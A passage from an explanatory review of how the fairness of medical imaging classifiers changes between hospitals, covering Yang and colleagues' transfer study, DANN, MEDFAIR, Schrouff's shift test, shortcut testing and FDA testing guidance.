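Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC on the outside images, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five pairs and positive but below 0.5 for three. For effusion and age it was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest outside. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

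The loss of the link between the sensitive attribute and the label cannot explain these failures by itself. If only the disease rates within groups change and the cut-off stays the same, each group keeps its error rates. Each model's gap would then be the same at the new hospitals as at the original one, and the correlation would be close to 1. The result for effusion and age fits that prediction, but the weak and negative correlations must have another cause. Perhaps the same disease looked different at the new hospitals, staff there recorded it differently, or the cut-offs changed.

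Chance may also have played a part. A correlation of −0.50 with the published P value of 0.0044 implies a comparison of about 30 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.73 to −0.18. The gaps are also uncertain. The Boston test set had 5,027 images of Black women, and at the overall rate of 3.4%, only about 170 would show a pneumothorax. An error rate estimated from 170 images can easily be off by 7 percentage points. All the models were tested on the same images, though, so comparisons between them are less uncertain than that.

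The team tested whether the hospitals differed in overall disease rates, disease rates within groups, the images as a whole and the images within groups, and found significant differences in all four. So the link between group and disease did change, along with much else. None of these tests compared patients who shared both a group and a diagnosis, which is the comparison needed to tell whether error rates should carry over. A test on all images from a group would detect a difference even if only the disease rate had changed, because images of patients with the disease differ from images of those without it.

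### How a 3-point gap appeared

To trace where an unfair result comes from, Yang and colleagues split the gap at the new hospital into three parts:

new gap = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

In their main example, they trained a standard model on the Stanford images to recognise X-rays with no finding and tested it on the Boston images, the reverse of the usual direction. At Stanford, the false-positive rates of women and men differed by −0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. The model was therefore more likely to miss illness in both sexes in Boston, especially in women.

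The rounded figures add up to 3.0 (−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8). A starting gap of +0.1 would give exactly 3.2, so a sign may be wrong. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion that almost all of the gap came from the change in women's error rate.

The formula holds for any model and any two datasets. It shows whose error rate changed, but not why. If only disease rates had changed and the cut-off had stayed the same, neither error rate would have changed.

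The cut-off probably did not stay the same. According to the paper's Methods section, the team chose the one that maximised the F1 score, separately for each dataset, label, algorithm and attribute. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model flags with the share of flagged cases that are true:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

This score depends on how common the label is, and "no finding" applied to 10.0% of the Stanford images but 39.8% of the Boston ones. For example, a made-up model might give each X-ray a high, medium or low score. It gives a high score to 40% of clear X-rays and 2% of abnormal ones, a medium score to 40% of clear ones and 18% of abnormal ones, and a low score to the rest.

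| Share of X-rays that are clear | F1 if only high scores count as clear | F1 if medium scores count too | False-positive rate at the better cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.44 | 2% |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 20% |

Both rows use the same model and the same clear and abnormal X-rays, and only the proportions of clear and abnormal X-rays differ. That difference moves the best cut-off and raises the false-positive rate tenfold. Suppose 22% of women's abnormal X-rays and 14% of men's get the medium score. The gap between the sexes is then zero at the first cut-off and 8 points at the second.

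The real error rates changed in the direction this account predicts, rising for both sexes when clear X-rays became four times as common. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also attributes the change to a "shift in the operating point", meaning the model's combination of error rates. However, the operating point can move even under a fixed cut-off if the images look different. Applying the Stanford cut-off unchanged to the Boston images would distinguish the two explanations.

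If the cut-off caused most of the gap, hospital staff could reduce it by choosing a different cut-off. But if the model detects illness less well in Boston women than in Stanford women, changing the cut-off can only exchange one kind of error for another.

### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model using data from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only such data, after discarding models whose AUROC was more than about 5% below that of the best standard model. One rule picks the model with the smallest fairness gap on that data, and another picks the model whose internal features predict the attribute least accurately. For each outside dataset, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than that of the fairest available model, which a developer could identify only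 by using the outside data.

The comparison covered 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original dataset. The team then took the model with the smallest gap on the original dataset from each of the six algorithms, and the DANN models came closest to the fairest model available for the outside data.

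These are the most encouraging results for removing demographic information, because they come from real hospitals. But they are less certain than the published P values suggest. Those values are about 10⁻⁹³ for the selection rule and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against standard training. The test compares the ranks of two sets of 42 values, so its P value cannot fall below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every value in one set ranks above every value in the other. The published P values must therefore come from the 1,000 random redraws of the data that the team used to calculate confidence intervals. More redraws would make them smaller without adding any evidence.

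The 42 combinations also overlap heavily. Stanford's collection supplies 16 of them, and NIH, PadChest and VinDr supply eight each. SIIM supplies the other two. Stanford's is the only outside collection that records race, so the evidence on race, alone or combined with sex, comes from eight combinations at a single hospital.

A network can also encode little about sex because it has learned little about the image as a whole. If the best standard model had an AUROC of 0.85, the rule would admit models down to about 0.81. A weaker model may have smaller gaps only because it performs worse for everyone, which is a form of levelling down. In the extreme case, a model that assigns scores at random has no gap at any hospital. Yang and colleagues checked that the admitted models also performed satisfactorily on the outside data, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

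The size of the gap also depends on the cut-offs. If the team chose new cut-offs for each outside dataset, they needed diagnoses from the new hospital. A hospital that used one of these models with its original cut-off could see a different gap from the one reported.

### Does DANN's success contradict the theory?

The proof that removal cannot be both effective and harmless, which Jones and Glocker restated in 2025, applies only if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The outside hospitals' data clearly did not, so an improvement there is compatible with the proof. The proof also concerns how much information about the diagnosis remains after removal, while Yang and colleagues compared gaps in error rates.

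The home results seem harder to reconcile with it, since DANN closed the age gap in Boston with little loss of AUROC. But DANN may have removed only part of the information. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information, and they suggest that this failure explains the benefits reported in earlier work. On this view, the adversarial penalty acts as a mild regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting incidental details of its training images. In their own X-ray results, a medium marginal penalty worked better than a strong one, which fits this view.

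In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) found that DANN could remove little information about patients' characteristics from a model's features. They trained models for the same four labels on CheXpert, then tried to predict those characteristics from the trained models' features.

| | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting sex | 86.22% | 85.95% |
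| Accuracy of predicting age group | 72.32% | 70.94% |
| Accuracy of predicting ethnicity | 62.00% | 61.94% |
| Equalized-odds gap | 15.41% | 15.73% |
| AUROC | 0.838 | 0.818 |

DANN left almost all the information in place and didn't make the model fairer. The fairness result differs from what Yang and colleagues saw in Boston. Sun and colleagues measured fairness another way, by comparing eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity together. Yang and colleagues had also searched many settings for the DANN model with the smallest gap. DANN may well produce some fairer models without making the typical model fairer.

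The theorem, the incomplete removal and DANN's good results at other hospitals are therefore consistent. The regularisation account is still a conjecture, because Parikh and colleagues did not test it on images from an unseen hospital, and the comparison by Yang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of removing demographic information from that of training a simpler model. A developer could reasonably include DANN among the candidates, but its success in one large study does not prove that the finished model ignores the attribute.

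### A benchmark without a winner

Fairness algorithms did less well in an earlier benchmark, *MEDFAIR*. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models with 11 algorithms, including standard training, on ten datasets of X-rays, skin and eye images, CT scans and brain scans. They ranked the algorithms for each combination of dataset and attribute by overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC and the gap between the best and worst groups. No algorithm was significantly better than standard training on any of the three measures.

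They also trained models on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, and vice versa, and did the same with two sets of brain scans, one from scanners with weaker magnets and one from scanners with stronger magnets. Again, no method did significantly better than standard training. Some methods that had ranked above it on the dataset they were trained on fell below it on the other.

SWAD ranked best for both overall and worst-group AUROC, at the training hospital and at other hospitals. It averages the model's weights from many points late in training and has no access to the sensitive attribute. Zong and colleagues suggest that it does well because it does not rely on assumptions about the source of the bias, whereas real datasets contain several kinds of bias at once. Such methods can improve performance for every group and still widen the gap between groups. They argue that a hospital should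 care most about the worst-off group when it makes diagnoses, and about the gap when it rations scarce resources such as intensive-care beds.

With standard training alone, choosing settings by the worst-off group's performance instead of overall performance significantly improved that group's AUROC. The loss in overall AUROC was not significant.

MEDFAIR's negative result could easily hide a modest improvement. With three attributes for the X-rays and two for the brain scans, there can be at most ten comparisons across datasets, counting both directions. By the standard formula for this kind of test, an algorithm would then have to rank an average of nearly five places above standard training, out of eleven, to count as significantly better. The smaller set of brain scans also has only 110 images, which makes a modest improvement harder to detect.

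MEDFAIR's main results concern AUROC, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a cut-off. An algorithm could narrow the gap in error rates without changing the gap in AUROC. Both studies suggest that a ranking of methods from one hospital may not hold at another.

### Foundation models at two hospitals

Many recent models use large pre-trained encoders, also called foundation models. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2025 review, found that foundation models still lacked comprehensive fairness benchmarks.

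Lotfinia and colleagues have since tested 133 models based on 13 public encoders, including several trained on medical images. For the 117 chest X-ray models, they fitted each classifier to images from several hospitals together and set one cut-off for everyone. The study shows how a model with a single cut-off behaves at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in Stanford. Both contributed training images, so the study does not show what happens at an unseen hospital.

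| Test patients | Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | Models with a significant race gap in false-positive rate | Median gap in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals combined | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| Boston | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| Stanford | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

The gaps in false-positive rates persisted within each hospital, but combining the hospitals made them look much larger. Among patients without pneumothorax, one model flagged the condition in 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. About three quarters of the Asian test patients came from Stanford and all the Hispanic ones came from Boston, so differences between the hospitals may explain much of that gap.

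Yang and colleagues by default merged their five outside collections into one test set, so the same problem could have distorted their results for age and sex. Merging cannot have distorted the race results, because only one of the five collections recorded race.

The Boston gap was twice the size of the Stanford gap. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the study compared four racial groups in Boston and three at Stanford, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow with the number of groups. The lack of significant AUROC gaps also doesn't prove that the rankings were equally good. In Boston the median AUROC gap was 0.060, and the threshold for significance was about 0.082.

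Changing the encoder hardly helped. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial category. The median gap in false-positive rates within hospitals was 0.096 with the race-balanced encoders and 0.089 with the others. Even an untrained encoder with random weights gave a gap of 0.093. The researchers therefore advise hospitals to examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether separate cut-offs would remove the gaps.

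### Other recent tests

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline the heart on MRI scans. Oversampling narrowed the accuracy gap between ethnic groups on scans from the original source but not on outside scans. The paper presents this as consistent with the findings of Yang and colleagues, but the support is weak because the uncorrected model had no significant gap on the outside scans, so there was little to narrow. Cropping the images around the heart improved accuracy for both groups on the outside scans.

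Methods based on synthetic images have had mixed results. Moroianu and colleagues' synthetic X-rays, described earlier, narrowed the average gap in missed diagnoses across several hospitals. *FairGen* (2026) trains an image generator to match doctors' preferences about which anatomical details look right. Its accuracy remained competitive on three outside collections, but it was fairer than other methods on only some fairness measures. The paper describes these results as evidence of transfer between benchmarks rather than a clinical test.

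Other new methods have still been tested only on data from the same source as their training data. Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, note that fairness improvements are often brittle when the setting changes, but their main results come from random splits of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with training and testing done separately on each. On CheXpert, the ratio between the lowest and highest true-positive rates across racial groups rose from 0.48 to 0.80, where 1 means equality. Yang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same improvement at other hospitals. Sun and colleagues' own method, which cut the equalized-odds gap from 15.41% to 10.86%, has also been tested only on CheXpert images.

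Later work therefore supports the finding that fairness at one hospital is a poor guarantee of fairness at another. None of these studies replicates the more hopeful result that models encoding less about a sensitive attribute stay fairer at other hospitals. Replicating it would require many models, several hospitals and a fixed cut-off, ideally with enough patients to compare error rates within each group and diagnosis.

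Such tests are rare even in fields with many published models. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their model on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points by body-mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. No study had fixed a remedy in advance and then tested it on new patients.

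## Testing which part of the data has changed before choosing a method

If a model becomes less fair at a new hospital, the right remedy depends on what has changed. Schrouff and colleagues designed a test to detect the change using a small labelled sample from the new site. The test includes a comparison between patients who share a group and a diagnosis, which Yang and colleagues' study lacked.

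### Comparing two sites one variable at a time

The test checks which variables in a causal diagram, such as the earlier one for skin disease, have an arrow from the site variable S. An arrow means that the variable differs between sites even after accounting for its other causes. For example, a site with older patients will see more age-related disease even if nothing else differs, so testing for an arrow from S to disease requires comparing patients of the same age.

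For each variable U in the diagram, the test works as follows:

1. List the direct causes of U.
2. Split the data from each site into two parts. On one part, train a classifier to guess a patient's site from those causes alone.
3. Use the classifier to calculate weights for the patients in the other part, proportional to 1 / P(causes of U | S = s). The causes then have the same distribution at both sites.
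4. Compare the weighted averages of U at the two sites with a t-test.
5. Repeat this on random redraws of the data and combine the results into one P value.

Age and sex have no causes in the diagram, so the test compares them without weights. An image has too many dimensions to compare directly, so the team trains a model at the original site to predict the diagnosis from the image and uses the model's output as U.

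This summary omits any difference between images that does not affect the output. If a hospital summarizes images using the scores of the model it plans to adopt, the omitted differences matter little for judging that model, because its error rates depend only on its scores. However, a model retrained later might respond to those differences.

### How often the test is wrong

To measure false alarms, the team compared random samples of its US skin data with each other. At a significance threshold of 5%, the test detected a difference in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons for the diagnoses and 2% to 7% for the images. These comparisons used 10,000 cases to fit the weights and 1,000 for the test. With fewer cases to fit the weights, the false-alarm rate varied more.

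The team also checked whether the test could detect a known change by removing some cases so that the average acne patient was about ten years older. The test correctly found a change in age and in the diagnoses, especially acne, but not in the images.

Another check, in which the team shuffled the diagnoses at random, is less reassuring. The test found a change in 19 of the 27 diagnostic categories but none in the images. It should have found one there too, because it is supposed to compare images of patients with the same diagnosis, and those had changed completely. Cases labelled as acne, for example, now showed all kinds of conditions. The test probably missed this because it compares averages over all diagnoses, so images that move from one diagnosis to another can cancel out. The team still counts the result as a success because nobody had altered the images themselves.

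The test can miss a vanishing link for the same reason. In the running example, the average disease rate over both groups stays at 25%, so the test detects no change. Comparing the sites within each group solves the problem. If the training hospital's rates are known precisely, testing about 80 randomly chosen patients from each group at the new clinic gives at least an 80% chance of detecting the change in that group.

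A significant result is therefore evidence of a change, but a non-significant one does not show that nothing has changed. Schrouff and colleagues recommend the test for finding potential problems, not for confirming that a part of the data is stable. The test also cannot detect changes in variables that one of the sites did not record.

### Skin images from the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus a category for everything else. For each case, the model received one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The team tested it on 1,924 other US cases and 1,843 from Colombia. The table shows how often the recorded condition was among the model's top three suggestions, averaged over ten training runs.

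| Patients | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Aged 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| Aged 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |
| Women | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| Men | 87.8% | 79.9% |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points, while the gap between the sexes stayed at about one point. A developer who looked only at the US results would have had no reason to expect a problem with age.

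The test detected changes in all three parts of the diagram. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, the frequency of three conditions differed significantly. The images also differed after the team accounted for diagnosis, age and sex. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

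Differences in disease rates cannot explain the whole age gap. For seborrhoeic keratosis alone, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, which is the opposite of the overall pattern. The numbers for single conditions are small, but this reversal suggests that a correction that treats every condition the same way would probably fail.

The same model had an even larger age gap, about 21 points, on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the frequencies of 25 conditions had changed. Label quality may also have differed, because biopsies had confirmed some of the diagnoses at these clinics, while clinicians had supplied the US labels. The test cannot distinguish a change in disease rates from a change in labelling, since both appear as an arrow from S to Y.

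Adding the Australian data to the US training data barely changed the age gap in Colombia. Counting only the model's first suggestion, the gap was 11.5 points before and 11.4 after. The added data did not make the training data match the Colombian patients, although more varied training data can help a model in general.

### A fairness correction that backfired in intensive care

The other case uses hospital records. The team predicted whether patients in a Boston hospital would stay in intensive care for more than three days, using data from their first 24 hours there. The training data came from 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units. The new site was the same hospital's two cardiac units, with 10,442 patients.

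Overall accuracy was about the same in both places, at 79% and 80%, and so was the largest gap between age groups, at about 7 points. But in the general units the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for younger ones, while in the cardiac units this group was among those for which it was most accurate. A hospital that compared only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

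The team then adjusted the model's predictions to enforce equalized odds by age, using data from the general units.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | – | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction nearly removed the unfairness in the general units but made it worse in the cardiac units. Enforcing demographic parity instead did not help in the cardiac units either.

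An equalized-odds gap of 0.00001 is too small to have come from a fresh sample of this size, where chance alone would produce a gap of several percentage points. The team probably measured it on the same patients they used to fit the correction. Some of the failure in the cardiac units could therefore be due to overfitting. Testing the correction on other patients from the general units would show how much.

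The test detected differences between patients in the cardiac and general units in age and sex, in five of 30 earlier illnesses, and in treatments. It detected no further change in laboratory results and vital signs (P = 0.45) or in length of stay (P = 0.18). These last two results are weak evidence of stability, because the comparison depended heavily on the few patients in the general units who resembled those in the cardiac units. The overlap was small enough that a classifier predicted a patient's type of unit from age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments with 87% accuracy.

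This case shows that a fairness correction can do harm when its developer does not know what will change. It is not evidence of what happens when a link disappears, because the reason for admission changed along with almost everything else.

### Why unequal accuracy can mislead

Both cases measure fairness partly by differences in accuracy. As Pfohl and colleagues point out, even the best possible model usually has such differences.

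For example, in both groups of the running example, a classifier might detect 70% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. Its accuracy at the training hospital is 82% in group 1 and 88% in group 0. The gap exists only because sick patients are harder to classify and group 1 has more of them. Making the model worse for group 0 would close the gap without helping anyone.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each group with a weighted version of the whole population. The analyst chooses a control variable V, such as the diagnosis, and gives each patient a weight of P(A = a | V). The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a, so that distribution can't explain any remaining difference in performance. In the example, weighting everyone to match group 1's disease rate of 40% gives an accuracy of 82%, the same as group 1's.

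The right control depends on the causal diagram.

| How the groups differ | Control that accounts for the performance gap |
|---|---|
| Only in their inputs, with the same risk for a given input | The inputs |
| Only in disease rates | The diagnosis, if the model is not given the group |
| In how the disease looks, or in several ways | The risk score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

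Controlling for the inputs is almost useless for chest X-rays. An X-ray reveals sex so clearly that P(A = a | X) is close to 1 for members of the group and close to 0 for everyone else. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group, so even a very unfair model shows no difference.

Controlling for the score means checking whether patients with the same score have the same risk in every group. This is useful, but a poorly fitted model can pass this check. Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and US census tables, so it is unclear how well it works on images. They recommend using it alongside ordinary comparisons between groups.

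No such control helps if the data don't represent the patients a model will serve. In the earlier example of unequal access to a clinic, a model can be perfectly calibrated on the clinic's records and still be wrong for the wider population. Nobody could detect the error from the records alone.

### Does fairness change with what the model encodes?

Developers can look for one likely cause of unfairness before they have any data from a new site. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes how to vary the amount of information a network encodes about an attribute and see whether its fairness changes too:

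1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the attribute, here age.
2. Multiply the training signal from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode more about age, and a negative one makes them encode less, as in adversarial removal.
3. Train many networks with different factors. The team used 25 factors and five random starts for each, or 125 networks.
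4. Freeze each network and train a new predictor on its features. The more accurately this predicts age, the more age information the features contain.
5. Measure how much each network's true-positive and false-positive rates vary with age.
6. Discard networks with poor overall performance, and calculate the rank correlation between age information and unfairness.

A positive correlation suggests that the network uses age as a shortcut. The first three rows below come from the same collection of chest X-rays. The team dropped some patients to increase or remove the age difference between those with and without pleural effusion.

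| Task and training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of age information with unfairness | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, difference increased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin images | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The X-ray results are consistent with the test working. They also confirm that the amount of information in the features is a poor measure of unfairness by itself. Among networks whose features could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on the data with the increased difference were 24 times as unfair as those trained on the balanced data.

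The team also tested each network on the versions of the data used to train the others. Standard networks trained with the larger age difference had the highest AUROC on data with the same difference, but did worse on the other versions, including the balanced one. Testing them on balanced data is a small-scale example of the link between age and the label disappearing after training. Training on balanced data made the networks fairer without lowering AUROC.

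In a separate experiment on CheXpert, unfairness in detecting an enlarged heart increased with the amount of information about race (correlation 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the standard one and just as accurate.

The acne model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but the team found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels or photographs may be worse for them. If so, more examples of acne in older patients might help more than removing information about age. However, a weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation for acne (0.18) is almost as large as the one that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion (0.22).

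Shortcut testing requires a record of the attribute, and it works only if the training factor changes how much the network encodes that attribute. The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much damage the shortcut does. It also cannot predict whether the link between attribute and disease will hold at the new hospital, so the developer still needs data from there.

### What to collect and which method to choose

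A hospital that wants to test a model needs, for a sample of its own patients, the group, the image and a diagnosis made to a consistent standard. The sample should be random or consist of consecutive patients, so that its disease rates are representative. The hospital can then compare the sites in this order:

- the share of each group among the patients;
- the disease rate within each group;
- the model's scores within each combination of group and diagnosis.

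Comparing scores requires the most data. Detecting a fall in a group's true-positive rate from 70% to 60% takes about 170 sick patients from that group. That requires a random sample of about 690 people if the prevalence is 25%, but about 5,000 if it is 3.4%, as for pneumothorax in the Boston X-rays. Staff can add known cases from the records to reach the number they need, provided they do not select unusually severe ones. They must exclude these added cases when estimating disease rates.

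If disease rates seem to have changed, the same readers should label some images from both sites. This shows whether the patients differ or only the way their images were labelled.

The results point to different methods. For tasks in which the disease causes the image, the options are roughly these:

| What differs at the new site | What can help |
|---|---|
| Only the share of each group | Equalized odds achieved at the original site should carry over |
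| Only disease rates within groups | Recalibrate the scores or reweight the training data, using each group's new rate |
| Only the labelling | Relabel the data under one policy |
| Only the images of patients with the same group and diagnosis | Standardise the images, or train on labelled images from both sites with penalties that hide both group and site |
| Several of these | No method listed here guarantees a fair result |

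The running example belongs in the row for disease rates. For this kind of shift, Schrouff and colleagues recommend combining a fairness method with Lipton and colleagues' reweighting technique. When the link vanishes, the hospital has to apply the reweighting to each group separately, as Asiaee and Aryan do.

Fewer methods exist for tasks in which the input helps cause the outcome. For these tasks, Schrouff and colleagues know of no method that formally guarantees fairness when the outcome rate for a given input changes.

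When several parts of the data have changed, a hospital can retrain the model on labelled data from its own patients, but it must then test the model on other patients. Schrouff and colleagues also suggest running the model silently at first, scoring real patients without affecting their care. The hospital can also choose a task where mistakes do less harm, such as outlining an organ instead of diagnosing a disease. If the error rates remain unacceptable for one group, the hospital should not use the model for that purpose.

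### Can a hospital do without new diagnoses?

Because labels are expensive, some methods are designed to estimate a model's error from unlabelled patients. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a method for cases where the new site has a different patient population and the original site recorded outcomes for only some of its patients, such as those who received a follow-up test. In experiments on intensive-care records, it estimated the error at the new site more accurately than methods that handle only one of these problems.

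The method assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both sites, which nobody can verify without labels. This assumption is false when the link disappears because disease rates changed. In the running example, the method would use the training hospital's error rate for each kind of image and predict error rates of 34% for group 1 and 11% for group 0. The true rate at the new clinic is 25% for both groups.

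### Rules on testing and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers who want to market a device that uses AI generally test it on data from sites that weren't used to develop the model. The FDA considers a single site usually insufficient and suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the country may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers report results separately for relevant groups of patients and explain how they chose any cut-offs.

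In draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers using test data from other countries to compare disease prevalence, presentation and patient demographics there with those in the United States. These three factors correspond closely to the three arrows in the diagram for skin disease. The draft does not bind manufacturers. It was still not final in October 2026, when FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

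Testing at several sites would catch many of the failures described here, but it might miss those that occur when the link between the sensitive attribute and the label disappears. If all the test sites have the same link as the training data, a model that relies on it will pass at all of them.

A manufacturer may also need to change a model after approval. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that the manufacturer plans in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application. For example, a plan might describe how to recalibrate scores when disease rates change, though FDA would have to accept it first.

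Someone still has to notice that the rates have changed. A simple check is to compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who turn out to be sick. The table shows this comparison for the running example, using the model from standard training.

| Patients at the new clinic | Average predicted risk | Actually sick |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 39% | 25% |
| Group 0 | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone | 25% | 25% |

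The model would look perfectly calibrated to a clinic that monitors only the total across both groups. To find the error, the clinic has to record each patient's group and check the true diagnosis of enough patients in both groups, including some the model did not flag.
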